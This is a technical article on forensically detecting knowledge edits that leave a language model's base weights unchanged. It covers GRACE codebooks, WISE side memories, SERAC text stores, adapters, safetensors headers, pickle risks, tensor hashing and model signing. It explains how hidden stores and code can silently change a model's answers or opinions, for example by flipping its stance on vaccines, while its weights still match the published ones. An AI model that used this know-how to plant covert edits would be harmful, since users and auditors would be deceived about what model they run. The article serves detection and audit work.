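# Forensic traces of knowledge editors that add memories or adapters and leave base weights unchanged

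## How a model can be edited without changing its weights

Knowledge editing techniques change particular answers of a trained language model without retraining it. Some overwrite the model's weights. Others leave the weights unchanged and attach something to the model, such as a lookup table, a second copy of one matrix, a list of corrections in plain text, or a few extra neurons. Anyone who downloads a model may receive such an attachment with it, and comparing the model's weights with the originals will not reveal the edit. Where the edit can be stored depends on what the weights are and how people distribute them.

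### Weights, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with an integer code) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of the computation is multiplication by large arrays of numbers, which are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Each named array in a weight file is called a tensor.

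Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means a stack of layers of the same design. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, put the feed-forward blocks at two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and write the block, without its bias terms, as

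$$\mathrm{FFN}(f) = a \cdot W_v, \qquad a = \sigma(f^\top W_k)$$

Here $f$ is the vector that arrives from the attention block, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are weight matrices, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. (Llama models use one more matrix to compute $a$, but the last step is the same.) $W_v$ is called the feed-forward value matrix, and in Llama models its tensor has "down_proj" in its name. The word "value" comes from viewing the block as a memory whose output is a sum of the rows of $W_v$, each weighted by one entry of $a$. Much of the editing literature assumes that a model stores its facts in these value matrices, which is why so many editors modify them or add components beside them.

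The vectors $f$ and $a$ are activations, which a model computes for each input and then discards. They normally leave nothing on disk, but an editor can save them, as GRACE does.

### What a release contains

A release is everything that a publisher distributes together, in practice a folder, and the base model is the original published model from which the publisher says the release derives. A configuration file gives the architecture, the number of layers and the sizes of the matrices. The weights come in one or more large files, and if there are several, an index file lists which file holds each named tensor. Tokenizer files define how text becomes integer codes. Some releases also include Python code for architectures that the standard libraries do not cover, or adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that the loading software applies together with the base weights.

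Most of these models run in PyTorch, which lists a model's tensors by name in a table called the state dict. Ordinary saving writes out this table. According to Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* (2018), the state dict contains only learnable parameters and registered buffers (arrays that the programmer has explicitly declared part of the model). If a programmer attaches a list, a dictionary or a plain tensor to a layer, ordinary saving omits it without warning. An edit stored this way can work in the programmer's session but be missing from the uploaded file, unless the programmer saves it some other way.

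The file format also limits what an edit can look like. Safetensors is now the default format on the Hub, Hugging Face's site for sharing models, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The format's documentation, Hugging Face's *safetensors*, describes a file as eight bytes that give the length of the header, followed by the header and then the raw numbers. The header gives the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor. The raw numbers may contain no gaps, so nobody can hide unlisted bytes between two tensors. The format has no place for code that a loader would run. It does allow one optional table of text strings, named "metadata", which could hold a list of corrections in plain text and is easy to print along with the tensor names.

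Pickle is Python's older, general format, and it stores whole objects. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python executes when it loads the file. If somebody saves an edited model as one object, the pickle can include the lists and dictionaries that a state dict leaves out. It normally doesn't include the program that uses them. Inkawhich notes that a pickle of a model records a path to the file that defines the model's class, and loading fails if that file is missing. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how to get around this by putting Python source into the pickle as a string, which the loader then executes. Because a pickle can run code this way, loading an unknown one is dangerous. Python's pickletools module can print the instructions without running them, and the Hugging Face Hub lists the imports it finds in each uploaded pickle. In *Fickling's new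 AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits still described the use of pickle by major machine-learning frameworks as pervasive.

When an edit is stored outside the model's weights, a safetensors file can hold the edit's numbers, but the code that uses them must come from elsewhere. A pickle file can hold the numbers in any structure and can also be misused to carry the code.

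### Editing one fact

*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit with four items: a subject (United Kingdom), a relation (the Prime Minister of), the model's current answer (Boris Johnson) and the desired answer (Keir Starmer). After the edit, the model should complete the prompt "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Keir Starmer". *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the same question with Johnson as the new answer. People want editors partly because facts like this change.

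A good edit must change the answers to related prompts as well as the edited one, without changing the answers to unrelated prompts. Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answers change with it. For their Johnson example, the scope includes rewordings, the reverse question "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", and the true-or-false claim that Theresa May is the UK prime minister. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turns these requirements into the three measures that most later work reports. Reliability is the share of edited prompts that produce the new answer, generalization is the same share for rewordings, and locality is the share of unrelated prompts whose answers stay the same.

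The direct way to make the edit is to change a weight matrix. Liu and colleagues set out the arithmetic, with vectors as columns, so that the feed-forward value matrix $W$ multiplies from the left. Let $k$ be the activation that enters $W$ when the model reads about the United Kingdom. The block's output is then $Wk = v_{\text{old}}$, which leads to Johnson. The editor first finds a vector $v_{\text{new}}$ that would lead to Starmer, then looks for a change $\Delta$ such that $(W+\Delta)k$ comes out close to $v_{\text{new}}$ while outputs for unrelated activations hardly move. For a single edit, the widely used editor MEMIT has the solution

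$$\Delta = r\,k^\top\left(\mu C + k k^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad r = v_{\text{new}} - Wk$$

where $C$ summarizes the activations of a large body of unrelated text and $\mu$ sets how strongly to protect them. This is a column vector times a row vector, in other words a matrix of rank one. In Llama 3 8B the matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so $\Delta$ changes up to 58.7 million numbers, and two vectors with 18,432 numbers between them describe the whole change. Subtract the base matrix from the released one and, apart from rounding, $\Delta$ is what remains. It is hard to imagine a more legible trace.

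The other kind of editor leaves $W$ unchanged. Yao and colleagues distinguished methods that modify a model's parameters from methods that preserve them, and Liu and colleagues still use that division. The boundary is not quite settled, however. *WISE* trains a copy of a weight matrix and keeps the original, but *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as a parameter-modifying method that works with additional parameters. An examiner comparing weights can mostly ignore this dispute, because the comparison depends on whether the tensors that the base model also has are unchanged, and in WISE's design they are.

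### A store, a test and a replacement

Yao and colleagues define the edited model $f_e$ in terms of the original $f$ like this:

$$f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in the scope of the edit} \\ f(x) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

A weight-changing editor is meant to produce both lines from one altered set of weights. If $f$ has to stay exactly as it was, it already gives the second line, and the first must come from outside it. That requires three things. A store holds the new answer, or numbers that lead to it. A test checks whether the current input falls within the scope, because otherwise every question would get the answer "Keir Starmer". A replacement, at some point in the computation, substitutes the new material for what the base model would have produced.

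The best-known editors differ mainly in where they put these parts:

- GRACE, from Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attaches a codebook of saved activations and replacement activations to one layer, tests whether the incoming activation lies within a set distance (the deferral radius) of a saved one, and if so passes on the stored replacement instead of the layer's own output.
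- WISE keeps its edits in a changed copy of one feed-forward value matrix (the side memory), computes a routing score from the difference between copy and original, and uses the copy for inputs that score above a threshold.
- SERAC, the editor of Mitchell and colleagues, keeps edits as text outside the model, has a small scope classifier compare each input with them, and lets a second small model (the counterfactual model) answer in place of the base model when one matches.
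- Adapter and added-neuron editors put all three parts into a few extra parameters inside the network; T-Patcher, for instance, adds one neuron per mistake to the last feed-forward block, and that neuron should respond only to the input it corrects.

The scheme fits the last group least neatly. A plain low-rank adapter (LoRA) has no separate test. It adds its correction on every input, so training has to make that correction negligible wherever it does not belong. MELO is a hybrid, and the comparison of methods by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *EasyEdit*, a software package that implements many editors, gives the location of its edits as LoRA plus a codebook. Some methods train nothing. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) counts among the weight-preserving editors those that place the new fact and some demonstrations in the prompt, so the store is text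 and the base model itself produces the changed answer.

### What a subtraction of weights misses

For every tensor that the release shares with its base, a weight-preserving edit gives

$$W_{\text{release}} - W_{\text{base}} = 0$$

exactly, provided the publisher has not also converted the numbers to another format. The rank-one matrix that gives away a MEMIT edit is not there, and neither is any fainter version of it. More precise arithmetic will not help, and nor will a cleverer statistic on the differences, since there are no differences. The evidence has to be in what somebody added (extra tensors, an adapter, a text file, a small second model) or in what runs the model (Python code, configuration, the loading instructions).

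A codebook in a safetensors file does nothing until a program compares activations with it. That program must come with the release, belong to a library that the user installs, or run on a server that the user never sees. Added material is an inert addition if nothing in the release or its standard loader reads it, and an active addition if it affects the output when a user loads the release as its publisher instructs. Finding a suspicious tensor therefore does not show whether it affects the output.

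*Beyond Local Edits* (2026) points out that editors which store knowledge in external modules allow reversible editing. Removing the module restores the base model, so an examiner who finds the module can run the same release with and without it. If an edit changed the weights, the examiner would need the original weights to make this comparison.

The problem most often affects ordinary users of model-sharing sites. *SafePickle* (2026) counted almost 2.2 million model repositories on the Hugging Face Hub, and more than 36,000 user-made adapters for a single image generator, FLUX.1-dev. Most people who download these models and adapters know little about the publisher beyond an account name. Auditors may have the narrower task of certifying that a deployed model is the published one, and may be tempted to accept matching weights as evidence. An incident investigator starts with a model that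 has already given a strange answer and has to find out whether somebody put that answer there.

These editors were built to correct models' errors, not to deceive. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed GRACE for "spot-fixes" between larger retraining efforts, and in one test they used it to correct 1,392 false sentences in biographies that a language model had written. Wang and colleagues say they built WISE to correct outdated facts and invented answers. Leaving the weights unchanged also had a technical advantage. When Wang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to Llama 2 7B, the weight-changing editor ROME ended with a reliability of 0.01 and a locality of 0.00, because each change damaged earlier edits and the model's unrelated answers. GRACE ended with a reliability of 0.93 and WISE with 0.77, both with a locality of 1.00. That advantage has probably shrunk, since Liu and colleagues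 report a weight-changing editor that still works after 10,000 successive edits.

However, the mechanism works the same way whatever the content of the edit. Mitchell and colleagues also used SERAC to change the opinions a model expressed. Their small chat model had called vaccines bad and dangerous, but after they stored one line with the topic "vaccines" and the sentiment "positive", it answered that they were great. Storing "negative" for vaccines would have been just as easy. In another run, they stored "negative" for bananas, and a model that had expressed a love of bananas no longer expressed a liking for them.

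## Comparing a release with its claimed base model

To find a weight-preserving edit, an examiner needs an architecture diff, which compares tensor names and shapes, the list of files, the configuration and any code instead of the weight values. Most of the work needs neither a GPU nor a loaded model. It goes in this order:

1. Get the base model from its original publisher at a fixed revision.
2. List every file in both folders and hash it.
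3. Read the safetensors headers and the index file without loading the model.
4. Match the tensors of the two models by name, shape, number type and value.
5. Sort whatever is left into added, missing, renamed, reshaped and duplicated tensors.
6. Compare the configuration and any code line by line.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. The usual choice is SHA-256. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so equal hashes mean identical files.

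### Finding the right base

The publisher normally names the base model in the model card, the README file shown as the release's front page. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a field for this, base_model, which the uploader fills in. The Hub infers whether the release is an adapter, a merge, a quantized version or a fine-tune, unless the uploader sets the relation by hand. The documentation mentions no check of the claimed base against the weights. It lists four relations, but the Hub metadata published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) contain 11 different values for the relation, so some uploaders probably enter their own.

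The base_model field may also be empty. MathCoder-L-7B, a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for mathematics, has no base_model entry in its Hugging Face upload. Its README names Llama 2 in the text, and its configuration file still contains a path on the publishers' disk that ends in "Llama-2-7b-hf". Omissions like this partly motivate *TokenPrint* (2026), one of several recent attempts to infer a model's origin from the model itself.

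Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compute a score for shared ancestry from two checkpoints (saved sets of weights), without test data. In their case study on public Llama 2 checkpoints, the score correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. The score is symmetric, so it can't show which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tries to determine the order by using a third checkpoint from the same family. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses attention patterns and is intended to recognise a model even after fine-tuning, pruning, merging or quantization.

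These methods can suggest a base model when the model card doesn't name one, but they can't show that a release is unmodified, because they are designed to overlook modifications. If a release's only change is a weight-preserving edit, the examiner doesn't need them, since hashes of the shared tensors are enough to pick the base out of a list of candidates.

The examiner should fetch the base model by commit identifier. The Hub stores models in Git, a version-control system, where a commit identifier always refers to the same files, while a branch name such as "main" follows the latest upload. The examiner should also check earlier commits, because if the publisher has since corrected a tokenizer file, an unmodified copy released before the correction will differ from today's base only in that file.

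Hashes also let an examiner use somebody else's copy of the base model. Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b / model-00001-of-00002.safetensors* lists a SHA-256 that begins with 4ec71fd5 for a file that Hugging Face staff uploaded. An unrelated user's upload, on Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7b-hf / model-00001-of-00002.safetensors*, has the same hash, so either file can serve as the reference for these 9.98 GB. The match doesn't prove that the file is the one Meta released, which would take a hash from Meta or from somebody with good reason to know it.

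### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature can supply that link. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) announced a common specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The signing software creates and signs a manifest that, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, lists the path and hash of every file in the model. To verify a download, the software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest (*model transparency*, the signing library's README).

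Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training system obtain a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or an automated workflow. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so the signer does not need to guard a long-lived key. A transparency log records the signing, so a company can notice if an insider signs something in its name.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has integrated the specification. The October 2025 version of Sigstore's library, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labelled "alpha".

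A signature on the base model is more useful for finding edits than a signature on the release, because it shows that the reference copy is the one its publisher signed. A signature on the release shows who packaged it and that nobody has altered the files since, but it is also valid if the publisher added a codebook before signing.

A signature also does not record which base a release came from. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion of the library, ralphbean distinguishes signatures from provenance attestations, which describe how a model was built, and from bills of materials, which list its components, including any foundation models it uses. The library may eventually cover some of this, since *signing ml artifacts*, a Coalition for Secure AI paper, mentions support for signed provenance attestations as an aim for future releases. The two common formats for bills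 of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already record a model's lineage, but Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that they provide no cryptographic verification of it. For most releases, the claimed base is therefore unverified, and the way to test it is to compare the files.

### Files, headers and the index

An ordinary Llama 2 release contains few files. *Llama-2-7b-hf* on Hugging Face has two configuration files, two weight files of 9.98 GB and 3.5 GB, an index file of 26.8 kB and some small tokenizer files. Anything else needs an explanation, particularly Python files, pickles, an adapter folder, a second small model, or a text or database file whose purpose the README doesn't mention. The inventory should include hashes of the small files, because a plain-text list of corrections may take only a few kilobytes. Hugging Face's command-line tool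 can check a downloaded copy against the Hub (`hf cache verify`), with an option to fail the check if the local folder contains extra files.

An examiner can read the list of tensors before downloading any weights. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* gives a short script that fetches only the header of a safetensors file, in two small requests. If the release has an index file, that file also gives the total size of the tensors, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. A publisher can edit the index with a text editor, so the examiner should take the tensor names from the headers and check the index against them.

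The header also needs checking. Because the format allows no gaps in the data, the following should hold to the byte:

$$\text{file size} = 8 + \text{header length} + \sum_{\text{tensors}} \text{tensor size}$$

Hugging Face's specification, *Crate safetensors*, forbids two entries with the same name but warns that not all parsers enforce this. Python's built-in JSON reader, for example, silently keeps only the last entry with a repeated name. An examiner who uses it might see a different tensor from the one another loader reads, so the raw header is worth searching for repeated names. The header can be as large as 100 MB, including the free-text table, so the table could hold about a million sentences of a hundred characters. An unusually long header is therefore a reason to print the table.

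### The 291 tensors of Llama 2 7B

The base model's configuration determines how many tensors there should be. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Transform Llama config to Gemv scale*, reproduces the file for Llama 2 7B: 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, feed-forward blocks with an inner width of 11,008, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each layer has four attention matrices, three feed-forward matrices and two short normalization vectors, nine tensors in all. Outside the layers there are three more: the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, a last normalization vector, and the output matrix, which turns vectors into scores for the next token. That makes 32 × 9 + 3 = 291 names. The number of parameters is

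$$32\left(4\cdot 4096^2 + 3\cdot 4096\cdot 11008 + 2\cdot 4096\right) + 2\cdot 32000\cdot 4096 + 4096 = 6{,}738{,}415{,}616$$

and at two bytes each they take 13,476,831,232 bytes. The loading log in LangChain's *llama2 chat* confirms the 291 tensors for the chat version of the model.

Suppose somebody adds one tensor, a second copy of a single 4,096 × 11,008 feed-forward value matrix, which is roughly what WISE requires. The table compares the result with the plain base and with MathCoder-L-7B, whose index and configuration are on Hugging Face.

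| Release | Tensor names | Numbers stored | Bytes of tensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 291 | 6,738,415,616 | 13,476,831,232 |
| MathCoder-L-7B | 323 | 6,738,483,200 | 13,476,966,400 |
| Llama 2 7B with one added value matrix | 292 | 6,783,504,384 | 13,567,008,768 |

The added matrix increases the total by 90,177,536 bytes, or 0.67 per cent, which would still show in a listing rounded to two decimals. Such a listing would not show a store of a hundred vectors of 4,096 numbers, which takes 819,200 bytes in a file of 9.98 GB. The exact total and the list of names reveal both additions.

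MathCoder has 32 more tensor names than its base and 135,168 more bytes of tensor data, all of which can be explained. The publishers added eight tokens to the vocabulary, mostly markers for the parts of a conversation. This added eight rows of 4,096 numbers to both the embedding and the output matrix, which take 131,072 bytes in total. The other 4,096 bytes hold the 32 additional tensors, whose names all end in "inv_freq". Each is a table of 64 constants that older versions of the software saved once per layer. The two weight files exceed the tensor total by 37,568 bytes, which is the space for their headers. That is about 116 bytes per name, and the headers contain no long text.

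The calculation shows that nobody saved an extra memory in the weight files under its own name or in its own space. An examiner can do the calculation on a laptop in a few minutes. It doesn't show that MathCoder's weights equal Llama 2's, and they differ because the publishers fine-tuned them.

### Matching tensors when names or precision differ

Tensors that match in name, shape and number type can be compared byte by byte. The remaining tensors need a hash of their contents that excludes the name. If a tensor in the release has the same hash as a base tensor with a different name, it has been renamed. Resharding doesn't change these hashes, because they don't depend on which file contains the tensor. Renaming in only one layer deserves attention, because software that wraps a layer in another object, as GRACE does, often inserts a word into the names of that layer's tensors.

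Safetensors stores matrices row by row, so the examiner can use hashes to compare them in several other cases. If only the declared shape has changed, the bytes and the hash stay the same. If a program has stacked three attention matrices into one, each is still an unbroken run of rows that the examiner can hash separately. If a matrix has been transposed, the examiner has to reverse that before hashing it. Some conversions of Llama models change the order of rows in two of the attention matrices. For these, the examiner can hash each row and compare the sorted lists of hashes.

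Other file formats name tensors differently. Many people use the GGUF format to run models on ordinary computers. In a bug report by guranu (2023), the loading log for a GGUF copy of Code Llama 7B lists the embedding matrix as "token_embd.weight" and gives its dimensions in the opposite order. The log also shows 291 tensors, although Code Llama is a different model with a vocabulary of 32,016. A matching count is therefore weak evidence that two models are the same, and the examiner still has to compare shapes and values.

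Differences in precision cause more confusion. Llama 2's configuration specifies the type float16 and MathCoder's specifies bfloat16. Both types take two bytes, so the file size gives no hint of the change, but float16 keeps ten binary digits after the leading one and bfloat16 keeps seven. The float16 value 0.0999755859375 becomes 0.10009765625 in bfloat16. After such a conversion a plain subtraction finds small differences nearly everywhere, even if nobody has edited anything. It is better to convert the more precise copy to the less precise type, and then test for exact equality:

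$$\mathrm{round}_{\mathrm{bf16}}(W_{\text{base}}) = W_{\text{release}}$$

Rounding to bfloat16 changes a weight by at most one part in 256, except for values too close to zero for bfloat16 to represent normally, so a larger change has some other cause. If the release uses float32, the examiner has to convert the base to float32 instead, which preserves every float16 value exactly. If the weights still differ, the publisher may have converted them to bfloat16 and then to float32. The examiner can apply the same two conversions to the base and compare again before suspecting a more serious change.

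The tensors left over after this matching can be missing, added or duplicated. A missing tensor is in the base but not in the release. An added tensor has no counterpart in the base under any name, and GRACE's keys and values would appear here if the publisher saved them. A duplicated tensor has the same contents as another tensor in the same release. An exact search for duplicates misses edited copies, because changing a single number changes the hash. The examiner should therefore also calculate the correlation between every added matrix and each base matrix of the same shape. It will usually be close to zero for unrelated weight matrices and close to one for a lightly edited copy.

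### Configuration and code

The configuration of MathCoder-L-7B differs from the published Llama 2 configuration in five entries, none of which can hold an edit: the disk path, the number type, the vocabulary size, the version of Transformers (Hugging Face's standard library for loading models), and a padding token that the base doesn't define. A line-by-line comparison should normally find about this few differences.

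Some other configuration entries would be more serious. "architectures" names the model class the loader should build, so an unfamiliar name there means unfamiliar code. "auto_map" points the Transformers library to Python classes that the publisher supplies. The number of layers also matters. If the configuration lists 31 layers but the files contain tensors for 32, the standard loader builds a 31-layer model and leaves the extra layer's nine tensors unused.

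Tokenizer files need to be checked as carefully as the main configuration. They usually contain the chat template, which turns a conversation into the model's input text, and a publisher could add a sentence about the new prime minister to it. Swapping two vocabulary entries would make the release print one word in place of another. The generation settings can ban particular tokens or make them more likely. All of these changes alter answers without changing weights, though none is a knowledge editor in the strict sense. An ordinary text comparison finds them.

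The examiner should compare the release's Python files with the code that the base model's publisher distributes, or with the file for that architecture in the Transformers version that the configuration names. The examiner should look for additions that open a data file, contact a server, measure the distance between activations, or choose between two matrices depending on the input. The examiner needs a separate test to determine whether the release ever runs such code.

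### Harmless differences and how to recognise them

Most differences between a release and its base are not caused by editing. The most common cause is resharding, which splits the same weights into a different set of files. One Llama 7B release on Hugging Face has seven weight files of 1.66 to 1.99 GB, while the usual copy has two. In both, the weight files total about 13.5 GB and the index file is 26.8 kB. Resharding changes the hash of every weight file but not the names or content hashes of the tensors.

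Leftover buffers like MathCoder's come from changes in software. In *Unexpected `inv_freq` buffers in the checkpoint*, the Hub user sadra-barikbin reported that Transformers stopped including these tables in the state dict in version 4.32.0, so strict loading of an older file fails with an error about unexpected names. Hugging Face counts 137,022,720 numbers in GPT-2's file, although the model has 124,439,808 parameters. The surplus is exactly 12 × 1,024 × 1,024, because the file stores a mask for each of the 12 layers to stop the model from looking ahead in the text. GPT-NeoX-20B's file stores 44 such masks of 2,048 × 2,048, which account for the 184,549,376 one-byte numbers beside its ordinary weights.

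A familiar name doesn't prove that a buffer is harmless, because anybody can name a tensor "inv_freq". The buffer's contents can be checked, though, because the correct values are easy to calculate. For Llama 2, they are the numbers $10000^{-2i/128}$ for $i$ from 0 to 63, rounded to the data type in the file. A mask should contain only two values, in a triangular pattern. The loader's warnings can't safely replace this check, because a tensor whose name is on the loader's ignore list produces no warning, whatever it contains. *Fix unexpected `position_ids` keys when loading OwlViT models*, a change to the Transformers code, adds one family of leftover buffers to such a list.

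Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, complicates the comparison far more. The common GPTQ scheme replaces each large matrix with packed integers, a table of scales, a table of zero points and usually a list that assigns columns to groups. Llama 2 7B has 224 such matrices, so with all four tensors for each, its 291 tensor names become 963. A four-bit version with groups of 128 turns every 4,096 × 4,096 matrix into a 512 × 4,096 table of integers and a 32 × 4,096 table of scales. The details depend on the tool, because Hugging Face was still planning in April 2026 to formalise support for GPTQ and similar formats in safetensors. The pattern is regular, so an extra tensor that doesn't belong to one of these sets is still easy to see.

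The values are harder to check because quantization loses information. With plain rounding, each reconstructed weight should lie within half a step of the original, unless it was clipped at the end of the range. GPTQ adjusts some weights to compensate for errors in others, so the examiner would have to repeat the quantization with the same settings and sample texts to get an exact match. Quantization error could well hide a small weight-changing edit, but it is less likely to hide a weight-preserving edit, which adds tensors or files.

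Some models use one matrix for both the embedding and the output, and their files usually contain it once. Software that saves the two separately adds a tensor with the same hash as the embedding, which is harmless. Llama 2 has two different matrices, and its configuration sets "tie_word_embeddings" to false. If a release of Llama 2 lacked the output matrix and changed this setting to true, the model would wrongly use the embedding matrix to compute its output, so that difference would need an explanation.

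If a release enlarges the vocabulary, its first 32,000 rows should equal the base's rows unless the publisher also trained them, and each new row should correspond to a new tokenizer entry. Publishers sometimes round the vocabulary size up to suit the hardware, which leaves a few rows without a token. These rows typically contain zeros, small random numbers or copies of an average row, so large and varied numbers in them would be strange.

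Extra prediction heads guess several tokens ahead, to improve training or speed up generation. DeepSeek-V3's files, for instance, contain a 62nd layer for this purpose, while the ordinary model runs 61. The publisher should have documented such a head, and if the base has one too, the two heads' tensors should match. Vision modules are just as easy to spot. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2-VL-7B Files*, the file list for a model that reads images as well as text, includes image-preprocessing settings and a 55.1 kB index, about twice the size of Llama 2's. Image-encoder tensors in a release described as text-only would be a reason to look further. For either kind of module, the best reference is a different release of the same architecture, since the tensor names and shapes should agree exactly.

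### An edited base, and parts outside the release

The comparison finds only differences from the reference, so it can't detect an edit that the reference already contains. This can happen even if the original publisher was honest, because the declared base may itself be a modified model. For example, Hugging Face's documentation illustrates the base_model field with zephyr-7b-beta, a fine-tuned version of another company's model, Mistral 7B. If an edit was introduced at such an intermediate step, a release made from the intermediate model will match its declared base perfectly. The remedy is to trace the chain back to a model trained from scratch and repeat the comparison at every step. This still can't detect an edit in the first model, because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

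Parts of an edit may also be outside the folder. The README might include instructions to install a modified version of a standard library, or the code might download a file from another site when it starts. The examiner has to obtain and compare that material too. The operator of a web-hosted model can keep the store and the code that reads it on a server, and publish weight files that match the base byte for byte. Sharif points out that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a particular model version. Users of such a service therefore have no cryptographic proof that its answers come from the files the examiner checked.

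## GRACE codebooks: what is saved and what can be read from it

GRACE stores its edits as numbers attached to one layer of the model. A complete codebook contains the new answers and enough information to test guesses about the prompts that trigger them. Ordinary saving keeps only part of the codebook, so a downloaded file can show that somebody made an edit but lack the data needed to reproduce it.

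### How GRACE makes and uses an edit

Suppose someone uses GRACE to make Llama 2 7B complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Keir Starmer", and places the edit at the feed-forward value matrix of one layer. GRACE runs the prompt through the model and saves the activation that enters this matrix at the prompt's last token. This activation is the key, a list of 11,008 numbers that GRACE does not train.

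The value is a list of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the matrix's output. It starts as random numbers or a copy of the layer's own output. Gradient descent then adjusts it until the model produces "Keir Starmer" when the value replaces that output. Hartvigsen and colleagues used up to 100 steps and a learning rate of 1.0. They needed such a large rate because the editor affects the model only through the value it substitutes at this one layer.

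Each entry also gets a deferral radius, which starts at a user-chosen value, $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$. In the main experiments, $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ was 0.5 for question answering and 1.0 for the other two tasks.

When the edited model processes a prompt, GRACE measures the Euclidean distance $d$ from the incoming activation $h^{l-1}$ to every key $k_i$ and finds the nearest one, $i^*$. The layer's output is then

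$$h^l = \begin{cases} v_{i^*} & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_{i^*}) < \epsilon_{i^*} \\ f^l(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v_{i^*}$ is the value stored with the nearest key, $\epsilon_{i^*}$ is that key's radius and $f^l$ is the original layer. Only the nearest key counts. If it lies 0.6 away and has a radius of 0.5, the original layer answers, even if another key lies 0.8 away and has a radius of 1.0. Anyone who repeats the lookup outside the model has to follow the same rule.

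A new edit can change the codebook in three ways, depending on the distance $d_{\min}$ from its activation to the nearest existing key and on that key's radius $\epsilon_i$:

- Add: if $d_{\min} > \epsilon_i + \epsilon_{\text{init}}$, the two regions would not overlap, and GRACE appends a new entry.
- Expand: if they would overlap and both edits have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the existing radius and adds nothing.
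- Split: if they would overlap and the answers differ, GRACE appends a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

With $\epsilon_{\text{init}} = 1$ and one existing key of radius 1, an edit at distance 3 adds an entry. An edit at distance 1.4 also adds one if its answer is different, and both radii become 0.7. If its answer is the same, the published algorithm instead raises the existing radius to 2.

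GRACE uses the answer an existing entry produces to choose between expanding and splitting, so the paper describes a new entry as having four parts: the key, the value, the radius and the desired answer, or label. The lookup doesn't use the label, but it is the easiest part of the codebook to read.

### More edits than rows

Because one entry can absorb several edits, the number of rows in a codebook is usually smaller than the number of edits. Hartvigsen and colleagues report these sizes:

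| Task | Model | Edits | Rows | Edits per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering zsRE questions | T5, 60 million parameters | 1,000 | 137 | 7.30 |
| Sorting US Supreme Court documents by topic | BERT | 381 | 252 | 1.51 |
| Correcting false sentences in biographies | GPT-2 XL | 1,392 | 1,341 | 1.04 |

The 1,000 zsRE edits were five wordings each of 200 questions, so the codebook had fewer rows than there were questions. Each value leads to one answer, so a codebook needs at least as many rows as there are different answers. Each biography edit had a different target sentence, and nearly every edit needed its own row.

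One zsRE row served five questions about the Queen Victoria Building, all with the answer George McRae. Four asked who designed it, but the fifth asked who it was designed for. A codebook of 137 rows therefore shows that somebody made at least 137 edits, but not how many wordings they used or what those wordings were.

### The tensor names in an EasyEdit file

EasyEdit's version of GRACE replaces the chosen layer with an object called GRACEAdapter, which contains the original layer. What reaches an ordinary weight file depends on how this object stores each item, because the state dict lists only parameters and registered buffers. If somebody edits the value matrix of layer 27, the state dict contains four tensors whose names begin with "model.layers.27.mlp.down_proj":

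| Rest of the name | Contents |
|---|---|
| .weight | the original matrix |
| .values | the trained values, one row per codebook entry |
| .layer.weight | the original matrix again, in the same memory |
| .original_layer.weight | a separate copy of the original matrix |

The base model has only the first of these names. The adapter registers the matrix under its old name as well as the new one, so the architecture diff shows no missing tensors and three added ones, for a total of 294 names instead of 291. Three of the four tensors have identical contents and therefore the same content hash as the base matrix. In a model whose layers have bias terms, such as GPT-2, the old bias name disappears because the adapter re-registers only the weight.

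EasyEdit keeps the separate copy so that it can remove the adapter and restore the original layer. An earlier version of the code doesn't make this copy and produces 293 names. Removing the adapter also removes the codebook and leaves the model with its 291 ordinary names.

GRACEAdapter keeps the keys and radii as plain tensors and the labels as a Python list, so the state dict omits all three. It includes the values only because gradient descent has to train them, and PyTorch automatically registers any trainable parameter assigned to a layer. The "values" tensor doesn't exist until the first edit. If a file has the extra copies of the matrix but no values, somebody probably installed the adapter and never made an edit, or deleted the values afterwards.

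A file with these names is good evidence of an edit. It can't reproduce the edit, because it contains the replacement outputs but not the activations that should trigger them. EasyEdit can't use such a file directly, because a new GRACEAdapter has no parameter called "values" until somebody makes an edit, so strict loading fails on that name.

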